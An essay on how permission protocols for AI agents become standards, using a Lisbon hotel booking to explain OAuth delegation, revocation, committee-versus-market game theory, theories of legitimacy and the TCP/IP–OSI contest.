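# How Technical Standards for AI Agent Permissions Gain Authority and Legitimacy

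## Agent permissions and the four routes to a standard

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task. The model picks a step, the program carries it out with an outside tool and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the task ends. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung report in *AI Identity* (2026) that companies in finance, health care and IT already run agents that act across organisations without continuous human supervision. Such an agent needs permission to act, and the system it connects to needs a way to recognise that permission.

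A permission protocol is a technical specification that defines how a person grants an agent authority to act, how the agent shows that authority to others, and how the person limits or revokes it. Once enough companies follow the same specification, it works as a standard, and the people who wrote it have set terms between users, websites and the makers of agents, often without holding public office. Why companies follow one specification and ignore another is a question of fact, separate from whether the specification deserves to be followed.

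Suppose a traveller tells an agent to find and book a hotel room in Lisbon for three nights in May, at no more than 150 euros a night. The hotel sells rooms through its own site, where the traveller has an account and a stored card.

### Five questions in one booking

The hotel needs to know who the agent is and for whom it acts. If the traveller gives the agent her password, the site cannot distinguish the agent's login from her own. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every agent its own identifier and a credential that names both the agent and the user. Five engineers, from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity and OpenAI, sent this draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that maintains most internet protocols. The draft has no standing as a standard, and current practice falls short of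 what it proposes. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as parties with their own identity. The rest run them on shared keys or on credentials borrowed from a human.

The next question is what the agent may do, for how long, and how the traveller can withdraw permission. She may let it search for rooms but not charge her card. She may want the permission to end once the booking is made, or to cover every trip this year.

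Another question is when the agent must ask the user for approval. The agent might find a room at 148 euros that is within budget but non-refundable. Asking about every such detail would take the traveller longer than booking the room herself, but if the agent never asks, she may learn the terms only after she has been charged. Kasselman and colleagues let the server that issues the agent's credentials determine which requests need explicit confirmation. The server should then refuse the request or obtain the user's approval, for instance through a notification on her phone. They admit that the existing tool for this works poorly when the need for approval arises halfway through a task, and Otsuka and colleagues doubt that it can keep up with autonomous agents at all.

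The hotel might welcome agents that book rooms but block those that only collect prices, or it might want no automated customers at all. The site's permission is separate from the traveller's, because her consent covers her account and does not oblige the hotel to deal with her software.

Finally, someone has to answer for mistakes. If the agent books March instead of May, the traveller, the agent's maker and the hotel each have a reason to blame another. A protocol can at least preserve the evidence. Kasselman and colleagues require tamper-evident logs that record the agent, the user, the action, the decision to allow it and the time, but these records don't determine who pays for the room. Otsuka and colleagues write that no jurisdiction has yet built a liability framework for autonomous agents. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an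 agent exceeds its mandate. Ordinary contract law still applies, so someone will bear the loss, but the parties cannot easily tell in advance who it will be.

### How OAuth delegation works

OAuth 2.0 is already a widely used standard for setting the extent of a permission. It covers delegation, in which a person or organisation gives a program part of its own authority to act. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) begins with the problems of sharing passwords. A program that holds the password can do everything the account's owner can, with no time limit. The owner can shut out one program only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too, and a break-in at any one of them exposes the whole account. Hardt's example is a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. An agent that needs access to a customer's hotel account is in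 the same position.

OAuth distinguishes four parties. The traveller is the "resource owner" and the agent is the "client". The hotel's booking system, which guards her account, is the "resource server". An "authorization server" checks who she is and issues credentials; the hotel may run it on the same machine as the booking system or leave it to another company. In the most common form of the procedure, the booking then goes like this:

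1. The agent sends the traveller's browser to the authorization server with a request that contains the agent's identifier, the permissions it wants and an address to return to.
2. The traveller logs in there, so the agent never handles her password. A consent screen tells her which program is asking and for what, and she approves or refuses.
3. If she approves, the server sends her browser back to the agent with a single-use code. Hardt recommends that the code last ten minutes at most.
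4. The agent proves its own identity to the authorization server, hands in the code and receives an access token, a string of characters that stands for the permission. The token goes straight to the agent and does not pass through the browser, where someone might copy it.
5. The agent shows the token to the booking system, which checks it and reserves the room.

The token carries a scope, the named set of actions that it allows. In the protocol, a scope is a list of words separated by spaces, and the authorization server defines the words. If the hotel's server offers only the word "bookings" to cover searching, reserving and cancelling, the agent cannot request permission for just one of these actions, and the traveller cannot grant it. The server may grant a narrower scope than the agent requested, but it must tell the agent. Hardt also leaves the consent screen partly open, since the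 server may get its decision "by asking the resource owner or by establishing approval via other means".

Hardt's sample access token expires after one hour. To spare the traveller a new login every hour, the server can issue a refresh token, which the agent exchanges for new access tokens of the same or narrower scope. An agent with a refresh token can therefore keep acting long after the traveller has forgotten she approved it.

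*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a message that cancels a token, but the client sends it, and here the client is the agent. A traveller who no longer trusts her agent and wants to end its permission early has to do so at the authorization server, through whatever page its operator provides. Even then, the cancellation may not take effect immediately. Some booking systems check each token with the authorization server and detect the cancellation at once. Others can read everything they need from the token itself, so unless the booking system and authorization server have some extra arrangement, an agent that received a one-hour token at 10:00 and lost its permission at 10:05 could keep booking until 11:00. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived tokens as one way to limit the exposure. A newer draft, Parecki's *Global Token Revocation* (2026),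 would let a security tool or identity provider cancel all of a user's tokens with one request.

OAuth was designed for a single step of delegation, from the traveller to her agent. Suppose the agent passes the payment to a second agent. The hotel now receives a request from a program the traveller has never heard of, and core OAuth gives it no chain of delegation to trace back to her. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no technical standard covers the full life of a delegation, and that identity for agents needs a design from first principles. Kasselman and colleagues disagree. They think the field is reinventing things it already has, and that OAuth with its extensions, several of them still drafts, can meet most of the need. Their view seems right for a booking with one agent, since the five steps above are the same whether the client is a printing service or a language model, but the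 case for a new design gets stronger as the chain grows.

### Where a format ends and a right begins

For some choices in a permission protocol, all that matters is that everyone makes the same one. Separating scope words with a comma instead of a space, for example, would have worked just as well and left no hotel or traveller better or worse off. Other choices benefit one party at another's expense. Each of the five questions involves both kinds of choice.

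| Question | Needs only agreement | Divides rights |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent is and for whom it acts | Which field of the token holds the agent's name | Whether an agent must identify itself to a site at all |
| What it may do, for how long, how that ends | How to write a scope or a cancellation message | Who defines the scope words; who can cut off access |
| When the person must be asked | How the request for approval reaches her phone | Which actions need approval; whose approval screen counts |
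| What the site allows | Where a site publishes its terms for agents | Whether a site may turn away an agent its customer has authorised |
| Who answers for mistakes | What a log entry contains | Who pays; who may read the log |

Kasselman and colleagues try to limit their draft to formats. They leave out policy, meaning the rules by which an organisation decides what its agents may do, and advise against standardising it there because it depends on local risks, regulation and governance. That is sensible, but a format can still affect who is able to do what. Once every token names the agent, a hotel can admit a partner's agents and refuse a competitor's, which it could not do when they all looked like ordinary customers. If the format has no field for a spending limit, the traveller cannot set one through the protocol.

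Under the draft's rule on confirmation, a "yes" that the traveller clicks in the agent's window does not count as authorization until the authorization server has issued a matching grant. The rule has a solid security reason, since a hijacked agent could invent her consent. But it also takes the final decision from the company that made the agent and gives it to whoever runs the server, which in the Lisbon case may well be the hotel. Engineers can write such a rule with only security in mind. In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) draw on the internet-governance scholar Laura DeNardis to make the general point that when technical standards settle matters of public interest, it matters who sets them and how.

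### Four routes

A standard can gain its following by four routes, and the same specification may travel along more than one.

A standards body is an organisation that agrees specifications by a published procedure. States recognise some of these bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), but not the IETF or the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains web standards. OAuth 2.0 went through such a procedure at the IETF, where it received public review and the steering group approved it as representing the consensus of the IETF community.

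A consortium is a group of companies that funds and steers a specification, usually through votes or seats that come with membership. In the group behind Bluetooth, for example, a handful of "promoter" companies, mostly its founders, appoint most of the directors, while more than 30,000 companies implement the specification, according to Biddle's *Linux Foundation is Eating the World*.

A company can establish a standard through market dominance, without a committee. It publishes a specification, and others adopt it because the company's products or following are too large to ignore. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, began this way in 2024 before the company gave it to a foundation. A specification that becomes the norm through adoption, without ratification by a standards body, is usually called a de facto standard. A small hotel may adopt a protocol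 it dislikes because the agents that bring its guests support nothing else. *Understanding ICT Standardization* (2025), a set of course slides from the European standards institute ETSI, gives too generous an explanation when it attributes de facto standards to a critical mass of users who like them well enough.

The remaining route is law, where a government requires compliance with a standard or attaches legal advantages to it. The United States required all federal websites to support HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, by the end of 2016. Bucknall and colleagues count this order among three things that made HTTPS common, along with free certificates and browser warnings about unencrypted sites. The IETF, a standards body, had published the specification in 2000, so the government was requiring the use of an existing standard. Formal approval can also come after a standard is already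 in use. ETSI notes that a de facto standard becomes a formal one if a standards body approves it.

The line between standards bodies and consortia is disputed. The lawyer Brad Biddle set out the best-known taxonomy in *No Standard for Standards* (2017), with three classes: single-company efforts, consortia and formal standards organisations. Biddle defines an organisation as formal if it has some direct or indirect authority from government. The IETF has none, so it counts as a consortium, as do the W3C and Bluetooth. Bucknall and colleagues follow him and put the IETF in the same class as the industry foundation that now holds MCP. Nickerson and zur Muehlen go further in *Ecology of Standards Processes* and treat internet standards as de facto, since neither a state nor a formal body issues them.

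The balance between consortia and formal bodies depends on how each is defined. Biddle lists the organisations behind the main standards in a smartphone and finds eleven consortia and five formal bodies, which he takes as evidence that consortia matter more. Counting the IETF and the W3C as formal bodies instead would make it nine to seven. He acknowledges that the boundaries are "blurry" in practice and that some large consortia look much like formal bodies.

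For agent permissions, sorting standards by procedure is more useful than sorting them by state recognition, because many of the choices divide rights and the losing side will want to know how to object. The IETF has no members, and anyone may join a working group. The group's chairs look for rough consensus, which means they must see that objections are answered but need neither unanimity nor a majority vote. Large companies pay staff to take part full time, so open participation is worth less to a small hotel than to Google, but the hotel's owner can still argue a case without paying for membership, as a consortium might require. Law does not fit Biddle's scheme, because he sorts standards by who develops them and a legislature usually makes somebody else's text compulsory.

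### Adoption, authority and legitimacy

An item from the *Consortium Standards Bulletin*, republished by Linux Today, raises the old question of whether Microsoft Windows is a standard. Windows is clearly used widely enough to count as one, but it clearly did not go through a formal standards process. Three terms help distinguish such cases.

A specification has authority when others treat it as the one to follow, whatever their reason, whereas adoption is a count of who uses it. A hotel chain that tries out a booking protocol on one of its sites has adopted it, but the protocol has authority when the chain's engineers assume they will support it and decide only how. Authority does not require compulsion. Nottingham (2023) likens the IETF and the W3C to regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission, but the overview of his series *The Nature of Internet Standards* points out that no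 one requires companies to use most of what the two bodies publish.

Writers on standards often confuse two senses of legitimacy. In one, legitimacy is a belief that people hold. The sociologist Mark Suchman defined it in 1995 as a "generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms of some society. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which Suchman co-wrote, shortens this to "perceived appropriateness" and distinguishes what people have accepted without recent scrutiny from what they have examined and found proper. Most travellers who click "allow" on a consent screen have accepted it without examining it. A survey showing that people are comfortable with such screens would be evidence of legitimacy in this sense, but it would be of little use in judging whether the scope words behind the button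 were fair to them.

In the other sense, legitimacy is a standard of judgement, and an arrangement meets it by deserving to be followed, whatever people believe. The most useful criteria come from debates about the European Union. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from those affected having a say, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a process between input and output that is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation. She ties the three to Abraham Lincoln's phrase. Input is government by and of the people, output is government for the people, and throughput is governing *with* the people, a preposition she added. In the 2012 version of the article she calls all three "normative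 criteria", which makes them standards of judgement, although her account of output also includes whether policies resonate with citizens' values, which is partly a matter of belief.

In the Lisbon booking, input legitimacy depends on whether travellers and hotels had a voice in the protocol alongside the makers of agents. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether drafts were public, whether someone answered objections, and whether anyone can remove the people in charge. To assess output legitimacy, one would look at wrong bookings, unauthorised charges and how quickly a cancelled permission actually stops working. *Legitimacy of ICT Standardization* (2023), a legal study of technology standards, adopts Schmidt's scheme as the most relevant to the field and derives four working principles from it: participation, transparency, reason-giving and review. Bucknall and colleagues apply Schmidt's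 scheme to agent protocols but assess only input and throughput.

The scheme does not transfer easily. Scharpf concluded that the EU had to rely mainly on output, because Europeans lacked the common identity that makes a shared vote meaningful. The people a booking protocol affects have even less in common. A traveller, a hotelier in Lisbon and a software company in San Francisco share no electorate or parliament, and most of the people affected will never learn the protocol's name. Its legitimacy therefore seems to depend mainly on results. But a rule that lets hotels refuse agents is good for hotels and bad for travellers, so anyone judging the output first has to decide whose interests count, and by how much.

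## What theory predicts about markets, committees and leaders

Hotels and travellers may want different rules for booking agents, but both lose if there are too many sets of rules. A hotel that has to support five permission protocols pays for five pieces of software, and a traveller whose agent uses only one protocol can book only some hotels. Since the 1980s economists have modelled this mixture of shared and opposed interests to predict when firms will agree on one standard, how long they will take and how much they will waste in the process. Political scientists have asked what the winners owe to everyone affected by the result.

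### Network effects and tipping

A product has network effects when it becomes more useful as other people adopt it. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) distinguishes direct effects, which come from reaching more people, from indirect effects, which come from the goods used with the product. A telephone has direct effects, while a booking protocol has mostly indirect ones, because more travellers give hotels a reason to support it and more hotels attract more travellers.

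Suppose 60,000 travellers use one protocol and 40,000 use another that is just as good, and each hotel can afford to support only one. Every hotel chooses the protocol with 60,000 users. The other 40,000 travellers find no rooms and switch, so the protocol with a modest lead ends up with the whole market. Economists call this tipping. Expectations can also tip a market, because hotels that expect a protocol to win will support it early and so help it win. A standards body with no power of enforcement can therefore have influence. *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe 2013) points out that an endorsement alone may be enough when network effects are strong, since every firm wants to use the same standard as the others and the endorsement gives them one to agree on.

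Economists disagree about whether markets tip towards the better product. Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of an inferior design that won because it had an early lead. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute his evidence and think that markets usually settle on the best technology available, provided the gain from switching exceeds the cost. Farrell and Simcoe doubt that anyone can easily settle the question, since the ideal test would take two products of clearly different quality and give one, chosen at random, an early lead. The question is even harder to settle for permission protocols, because a protocol that hotels consider better may be worse for travellers.

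### One conflict, in a market and in a committee

The conflict can be modeled as a game between two firms with rival designs. Both gain if they use the same design, and each gains more if that design is its own. Suppose a firm earns €10 million if both adopt its design and €6 million if both adopt the rival's. If each keeps its own design, their products don't work together and neither earns anything. Each month without a decision costs each firm €1 million.

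*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways of playing a game like this. In the market version, the firms don't talk. Each can commit irrevocably, for instance by shipping a product, and if only one commits, the other follows. In the committee version, the firms negotiate before either commits.

Economists call the market version "grab the dollar": a player who reaches for the dollar alone gets it, but two who reach together both lose. Suppose both firms decide at the start of each month whether to ship or wait, and the rival ships with probability p. Shipping is then worth 10(1 − p), since a firm gets 10 if it moves alone and nothing if both move. Waiting gives the firm 6 if the rival moves. If the rival waits too, both face the same game a month later and 1 poorer. In a symmetric equilibrium both firms follow the same plan and neither can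 do better by changing it, so shipping and waiting must be worth the same:

10(1 − p) = 6p + (1 − p)[10(1 − p) − 1]

The solution is p = 1/2, where p is the probability that a firm ships in a given month. Each month, both firms ship with probability 1/4, neither does with probability 1/4, and exactly one does with probability 1/2. The firms wait only ten days on average, but a third of the time the contest ends with two incompatible products. Each firm's expected payoff is 5.

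In the committee, both firms argue for their own designs until one gives in, which game theorists call a war of attrition. Each month of holding out lowers a firm's payoff by 1. The firm gains only if its rival gives in, and the gain is then 10 − 6 = 4. If the rival gives in at a rate of r a month, the expected gain from holding out is 4r a month, which equals the loss when r = 1/4. At a higher rate the firm would always wait, and at a lower rate it would concede at once. In the symmetric equilibrium, both firms therefore concede at a rate of 1/4 a month, so each has about a 22% chance of giving in during any one month. Their combined rate is 1/2 a month, so agreement takes 2 months on average.

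If the loser gets 1 instead of 6, perhaps because the winner can charge it for patents, the gain from outlasting the rival rises to 9, the rate of concession falls to 1/9, and agreement takes 4.5 months on average. In general, the average delay is half the difference between the winner's and loser's payoffs, divided by the monthly cost of waiting.

On average, the firms gain nothing by holding out. A firm that is indifferent between conceding and holding out expects the same payoff from either, and conceding at once gives it 6. Averaging over the outcomes gives the same figure, because each firm wins half the time, which makes 8 on average, and loses 2 to delay. When the loser gets 1 instead of 6, the average is 5.5, each firm loses 4.5 to delay, and each is left with 1.

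| | Loser gets 6 | Loser gets 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Market: chance of incompatible products | 33% | 83% |
| Market: average delay | 10 days | Less than a day |
| Market: each firm expects | 5 | 0.9 |
| Committee: chance of incompatible products | 0% | 0% |
| Committee: average delay | 2 months | 4.5 months |
| Committee: each firm expects | 6 | 1 |
| Immediate coin toss: each firm expects | 8 | 5.5 |

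The committee does better in both columns, though only slightly when the loser gets 1. This matches Farrell and Saloner's general result that a committee is slower than a market but reaches agreement more often, and performs better even after accounting for the value of speed.

Farrell and Saloner also examined a mixture, in which the firms negotiate but either may still commit on its own. They found that this works better than a committee alone, even though a firm that can ship tomorrow has less reason to listen today. A firm that tires of the deadlock can end it by shipping, which gives the other good reason to follow. The more the firms need agreement relative to what divides them, the more the mixture resembles a pure committee. The result partly defends companies that sit in a working group while selling products built on their own drafts. But Farrell and Saloner measured the gain only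 to the firms in the game, which leaves out customers such as a hotel that has bought software for the losing draft.

### What a neutral tie-breaker changes

An outsider who tossed a coin on the first day would give each firm 8 on average instead of 6, without needing to know anything about the designs. But the toss has to come early. If the firms know it will come after one month, neither concedes before then, because waiting for the toss is worth 8 − 1 = 7 and conceding is worth 6. If it comes after two months or more, the firms gain nothing, because the delay cancels the whole benefit. When the loser gets 1, the toss has to come within four and a half months to leave them better off.

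Tossing a coin looks so attractive here because the designs are equally good, so waiting does not lead to a better choice. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) drops that assumption. In its model, proposals differ in quality, only the firm behind each proposal knows how good it is, and the public benefits from the better one. A firm with a strong proposal has more to gain from winning and holds out longer, so the war of attrition tends to pick the better design, but only after a delay. Whether an immediate random choice is better depends on how much the proposals differ in quality and how much harm the delay does.

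They also find that a neutral player who breaks deadlocks can improve on both methods, even without knowing anything about the proposals. If firms with weak proposals concede early to avoid further delay, two firms that are still deadlocked probably both have good proposals, so choosing between them at random does little harm. The chair of a working group could fill this role. But a firm with a weak proposal may expect the random choice and hold out for it, as both firms do in the one-month example.

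Another remedy is to narrow the gap between winning and losing. Suppose a standards body requires everyone to license patents free of charge, and this reduces the gap from 4 to 1. The average delay then falls from two months to about two weeks. Farrell and Simcoe add that smaller vested interests can strengthen the incentive to improve a proposal before the contest starts. Simcoe has tested the link between commercial stakes and delay using IETF data.

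The war of attrition also has lopsided equilibria. If everyone believes that one firm will never give in, the other should concede immediately, and the stubborn firm gets its 10. A company that has already put its design into millions of products can make that belief credible. The committee then only records the company's decision, and participants without such a product have little influence on it.

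### Leaders and converters

In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe describe four ways to make products work together: markets, committees, a leader strong enough to impose a standard, and converters that connect different systems without a common standard.

These paths do not correspond one-to-one with the four routes to authority. Standards bodies and consortia both rely on negotiation. Market dominance can be the result of a contest between designs or an advantage the leader already has. When a standard is set by law, the government is the leader. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on how the paths compare, so their ranking of benefits and drawbacks rests mostly on models and examples.

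A leader can end a deadlock quickly by choosing a standard itself. Whether it chooses well depends on what it gains. A company with a popular agent normally wants many hotels to accept that agent, so it has reason to offer them acceptable terms. Farrell and Simcoe say platform owners generally have this incentive, with several exceptions. An owner may restrict access if independent suppliers would strengthen a rival platform, or if controlling what others sell lets it charge different customers different prices. The first exception looks important for agent permissions. A format that let a traveller move all her permissions to a competing agent in one step would help her and every hotel, but the leading company would have the least reason to offer it.

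Simcoe argues that when a technology has network effects, the most efficient club includes everybody, because each new user makes the technology more valuable. A tennis club, by contrast, has to limit its membership because the courts fill up. The usual motive for keeping people out of a technology club is to charge for entry or to make exclusivity a selling point.

Governments can lead too. Farrell and Simcoe consider this relatively uncontroversial when agreement brings large gains, there is little scope for innovation and the merits of the options are fairly clear, as with daylight-saving time. In technical matters, they worry that governments may lack expertise, be captured by industry or lock in the option they backed. A rule that every agent must put its name in the same field of a token resembles the daylight-saving case. There is more doubt about the merits of a rule on which purchases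 need the traveller's approval, because nobody yet knows how often people can be interrupted before they start approving everything.

Converters let systems work together without agreeing on a single standard. Most shops accept several payment cards, and hotel software could similarly support several agent protocols. Nobody has to abandon an existing system, and whoever benefits from the connection usually pays for it. But the other side can block the converter. When Atari built one so that its customers could play Nintendo games, Nintendo stopped it by asserting rights over an encryption chip in each game.

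Converters may also lose information. A converter between image formats may blur a picture slightly, but for permissions the loss can be serious. Suppose the traveller's protocol lets her set a limit of 150 euros a night, and the hotel's protocol has no field for a limit. The converter can either refuse the booking or drop the limit and let the booking through. If it drops the limit, economists who count successful connections would record a success, even though her limit is lost.

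Farrell and Simcoe mention that when committees cannot agree on everything, they can compromise by standardising the parts they can agree on and leaving the rest to each vendor. OAuth does this with scope by letting each server define its own scope values. Such a standard gets finished sooner, and it leaves the disputed choices to whoever runs the server.

### Why a voluntary standard might need legitimacy

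In the economic models a standard is good if the players gain from it. Werle and Iversen (2006), in *Promoting Legitimacy in Technical Standardization*, apply a political test. They argue that voluntary standards, which only coordinate, need some kind of democratic legitimacy just as mandatory ones do. An earlier article, Iversen, Vedel and Werle (2004), in *Standardization and the Democratic Design of Information and Communication Technology*, supplies most of the steps:

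1. In a network technology, each person's choice affects the choices open to other people, including people who have not yet arrived.
2. Early choices are very hard to reverse once enough equipment and habit depend on them. Latecomers find their options narrowed by decisions in which they had no part.
3. Prices do not correct this. A market responds to people who pay, and it neglects effects on anyone else. Iversen and colleagues give the example of disabled users, who often lack the money to make suitable equipment worth selling.
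4. A standard that no law requires can therefore put pressure on people who would have preferred a different one.
5. People who hold that sort of power over others owe them a justification.

The demand for a justification is a moral claim. The rest of the argument is about how network technologies develop, and the economics of tipping supports much of it. The 60,000 users drew in the other 40,000, who switched because they could no longer find rooms, although their preferences had not changed. But some choices are much harder to reverse than others, as the dispute over QWERTY shows. A hotel that can replace its booking protocol with a software update is less trapped than a typist who has to relearn a keyboard.

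The obvious objection is that anyone may decline to follow a standard. Büthe (2010), in *Standards for Global Markets*, states that compliance with a standard, unlike compliance with a government regulation, is not mandatory unless a law or regulation adopts the standard. A hotel that dislikes a protocol can ignore it, so nobody has imposed a rule on the hotel. Pena, in *Civil Society and Technocratic Movements*, observes that because no government penalties back standards, their spread depends largely on how legitimate promoters and users think they are. One could conclude that the problem solves itself, since nobody would adopt a standard widely seen as unfair. Even Iversen and colleagues concede part of this, regarding input legitimacy as of minor importance while standards remain voluntary, though they add that lock-in creates pressure to comply.

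The objection works when firms can easily refuse a standard, but adoption is weak evidence of consent when refusing would leave them much worse off. In the committee game, a firm that gets 1 from its rival's design and 0 from standing alone will adopt the rival's design however unfair it thinks the outcome. Its adoption shows only that it prefers the rival's design to standing alone. Nottingham writes that successful internet standards constrain people's behaviour online because everyone else follows them, and "in that sense, they are mandatory".

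A defender of exit could accept all this and still deny that pressure needs a justification, which seems to be their best reply. People who would rather do business in Portuguese face heavy pressure to use English, and nobody demands a vote on it. The disadvantages of refusing to use English come from the free choices of millions of other people, who are entitled to make them.

The comparison with English fails at one point, because identifiable people choose a protocol's terms, often knowing who will gain, and can revise them later. A choice therefore needs more justification the harder it is to refuse and the more it affects who holds which rights. The choice of commas or spaces to separate the words in a scope needs almost none, but a rule that only the hotel's approval screen counts needs a good deal, at least once most hotels and agents depend on it. The right to decline belongs to whoever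 implements the protocol. The traveller does not implement it, so she can only stop using agents or stay somewhere else.

### Bringing in outside interests without more seats

Iversen and colleagues explain why trying to make standards legitimate by inviting everyone affected to take part has worked badly. Taking part requires membership fees, travel and months of expert labour, and most committees do not pay for it. In Germany, by an estimate they cite, 0.1% of the roughly 26,000 experts on the committees of DIN, the national standards organisation, represented employees, or about 26 people. In 2000 the European federation of environmental groups suspended its membership of an advisory body on standards that it considered unable to have any real impact.

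Adding seats also has drawbacks. Consensus gives each participant something close to a veto, so a committee with more diverse interests tends to take longer. Lay users may also have strong preferences about a technology without being able to turn them into a specification. A traveller knows she wants to be able to stop her agent, but she probably has no view on how long an access token should last.

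Werle and Iversen therefore look at what a committee treats as relevant, which they call the frame of standardization. They observe that standards organisations have been widening this frame to include non-technical and non-commercial interests and values, without directly involving the growing number of groups that hold them. The aim is output legitimacy. For a booking protocol, a wider frame might require engineers to explain in every draft how a person ends a permission, what she sees before she is charged, and how someone who cannot read the consent screen would use it.

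This is easier than finding a seat for every group, and it suits people who will never hear of the protocol. Its weakness is that the committee judges its own work. Engineers employed by agent makers may sincerely believe that a two-line notice is enough, and if no traveller or consumer group takes part, nobody has a reason to contradict them. A wider frame is much more useful if someone outside the working group can send a draft back.

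### How adoption changes who takes part

A specification goes through many versions, but both the models and the argument about legitimacy treat standard-setting as something that happens once. *Standardization Cycles* (Botzem and Dobusch, 2012) describes how each round affects the next. It separates the formation of a standard, which may include many parties or only one, from its diffusion among users. Broad participation in formation creates input legitimacy and can help or hinder diffusion. Wide diffusion makes the standard more useful for coordination, which the paper treats as output legitimacy, and so encourages further adoption. The standard's success then affects who gets to take part in revising it. Output legitimacy may add to input legitimacy or replace it.

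Botzem and Dobusch illustrate this with two cases that had opposite starting points. Microsoft developed Windows almost alone, after an early period of cooperation with IBM. In the mid-1980s, Windows was one of five comparable window systems for IBM-compatible computers. Microsoft already supplied DOS, the underlying operating system, which IBM had licensed instead of buying outright. It bundled DOS with Windows and announced new versions long before they were ready, which discouraged customers from choosing a competitor. As Windows gained users, other companies wrote more programs for it, which attracted more users. By the time Botzem and Dobusch wrote, Windows had held well over 90% of the desktop market for 15 years. That success reduced the pressure on Microsoft to involve others in designing the next version.

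With no serious competitor left in the market, Microsoft faced its main threat from antitrust authorities, and it turned to lobbying. It had done none before 1995 and spent $6.36 million on it in 2000. Anyone with the necessary skills could contribute to open-source rivals such as Linux, but this did little to win over desktop users. Munich, Vienna and Berlin tried to move their city offices to open-source software. By 2011 only Munich was still doing so, while Vienna and Berlin had delayed or abandoned the switch.

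International accounting standards, the rules by which companies prepare their financial reports, started with much wider participation. A federation of national accounting bodies set them, and its early standards were a lightly edited selection of existing national rules, some of which contradicted each other. For years the standards spread slowly and uncertainly, and their adoption depended on building coalitions with companies, governments and others. More than 100 countries eventually accepted them, many through legislation. Over the same period the organisation turned from a federation of professional bodies into a foundation with no institutional members. Botzem and Dobusch conclude that by then the two cases differed much less.

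The cases show that participation can shrink as adoption grows, but not how often this happens, because Botzem and Dobusch chose two famous successes and then developed their explanation from them, using existing studies and 33 interviews. Such a sample would miss standards whose open procedures kept them open or caused them to fail.

Treating adoption as a source of output legitimacy is also a problem, because high adoption is good evidence that a standard has authority but not that it deserves it. People may stay with a standard because it serves them well or because leaving is too hard, and its market share looks the same either way. For example, the cities that gave up on Linux did not show by doing so that they considered Windows fair.

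The cycle is a practical reason to settle the rules of participation for agent permissions early. A company whose protocol has few users needs hotels, banks and rival agent makers to support it, and may offer them votes or a right of appeal in return. Once nearly everyone uses the protocol, the company no longer needs to make such concessions.

### People who are neither makers nor buyers

Suppose the traveller books the Lisbon room for herself and a friend. The agent gives the hotel the friend's name and passport number. The friend has not bought an agent, chosen a protocol or clicked "allow", and she may never learn that software handled the booking.

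The friend has no payoff in the game between the two firms. An immediate coin toss gives each firm 8 on average, whether the winning design sends her passport number only to the hotel or also stores a copy with the agent's maker. Farrell and Simcoe's model of consensus allows for public benefit, but the war of attrition finds the better design only because the firm that owns it has more to gain from winning. If a firm can earn money from stored passport numbers, the more intrusive design is also more profitable. Its owner will hold out longer, so the delay that was supposed to select the better design will select the one that is worse for her.

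Large customers protect end users only incidentally. Farrell and Simcoe think the interests of powerful buyers often match those of end users, at least loosely, as long as the buyers' own competitive position is safe. A hotel chain may well insist on low error rates, which also help its guests, but it has no similar reason to object when another company keeps a copy of a guest's details.

Werle and Iversen's wider framework can include her, if the committee thinks to ask about people named in bookings they did not make. An economist could also add her to the game as a third player, but would first have to put a figure on the harm the disclosure does to her. Economists usually estimate such figures from what people buy and what they pay to avoid, and she neither bought nor refused anything in this transaction.

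## Histories of contests between standards

In the committee game, two firms had finished designs and lost the same amount from each month of delay. Few real contests meet those conditions. One side may have only a plan, a government may intervene with money or orders, and delay may benefit the company that already dominates the market. The oldest of the five cases below began in the 1970s, and the newest decided which protocol most agents now use to get permission.

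### TCP/IP against OSI

Computers on different networks can exchange data only if they follow common rules for addressing and delivering it. On the internet, those rules are a pair of protocols called TCP/IP. In the mid-1980s, most governments and large computer companies expected another family of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), to become the world's standard. In *OSI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013), the historian Andrew Russell reconstructs what happened.

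The dispute began over how networks should send data. In 1972 engineers from the United States, Britain and France formed a working group that wanted networks to send each packet separately, without first setting up a connection. IBM and the telephone monopolies preferred "virtual circuits", which imitated telephone calls and protected their existing revenue. In 1975 the group submitted an agreed protocol to the telephone industry's international standards committee, which rejected it as risky and untested. The group's chairman, Vint Cerf, resigned and went to ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where he and Bob Kahn developed TCP/IP with a small circle of contractors. Many of the other members regrouped at ISO, which set up a committee on OSI in 1977.

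ISO's rules gave any interested party the right to take part, and every proposal had to pass through four stages of drafting. Dozens of delegates from ten countries came to the first full meeting in 1978. Because participation was open, it included companies with little wish to see OSI succeed. John Day, a member of the US delegation, recalled that IBM's representatives intervened in other delegates' quarrels and "played them like a violin". When the computer engineers and the telephone engineers could not agree on whether to use separate packets or virtual circuits, they put both into OSI, which made it larger and harder to build. Deadlock did IBM little harm, because it went on selling its own network system while the committee debated.

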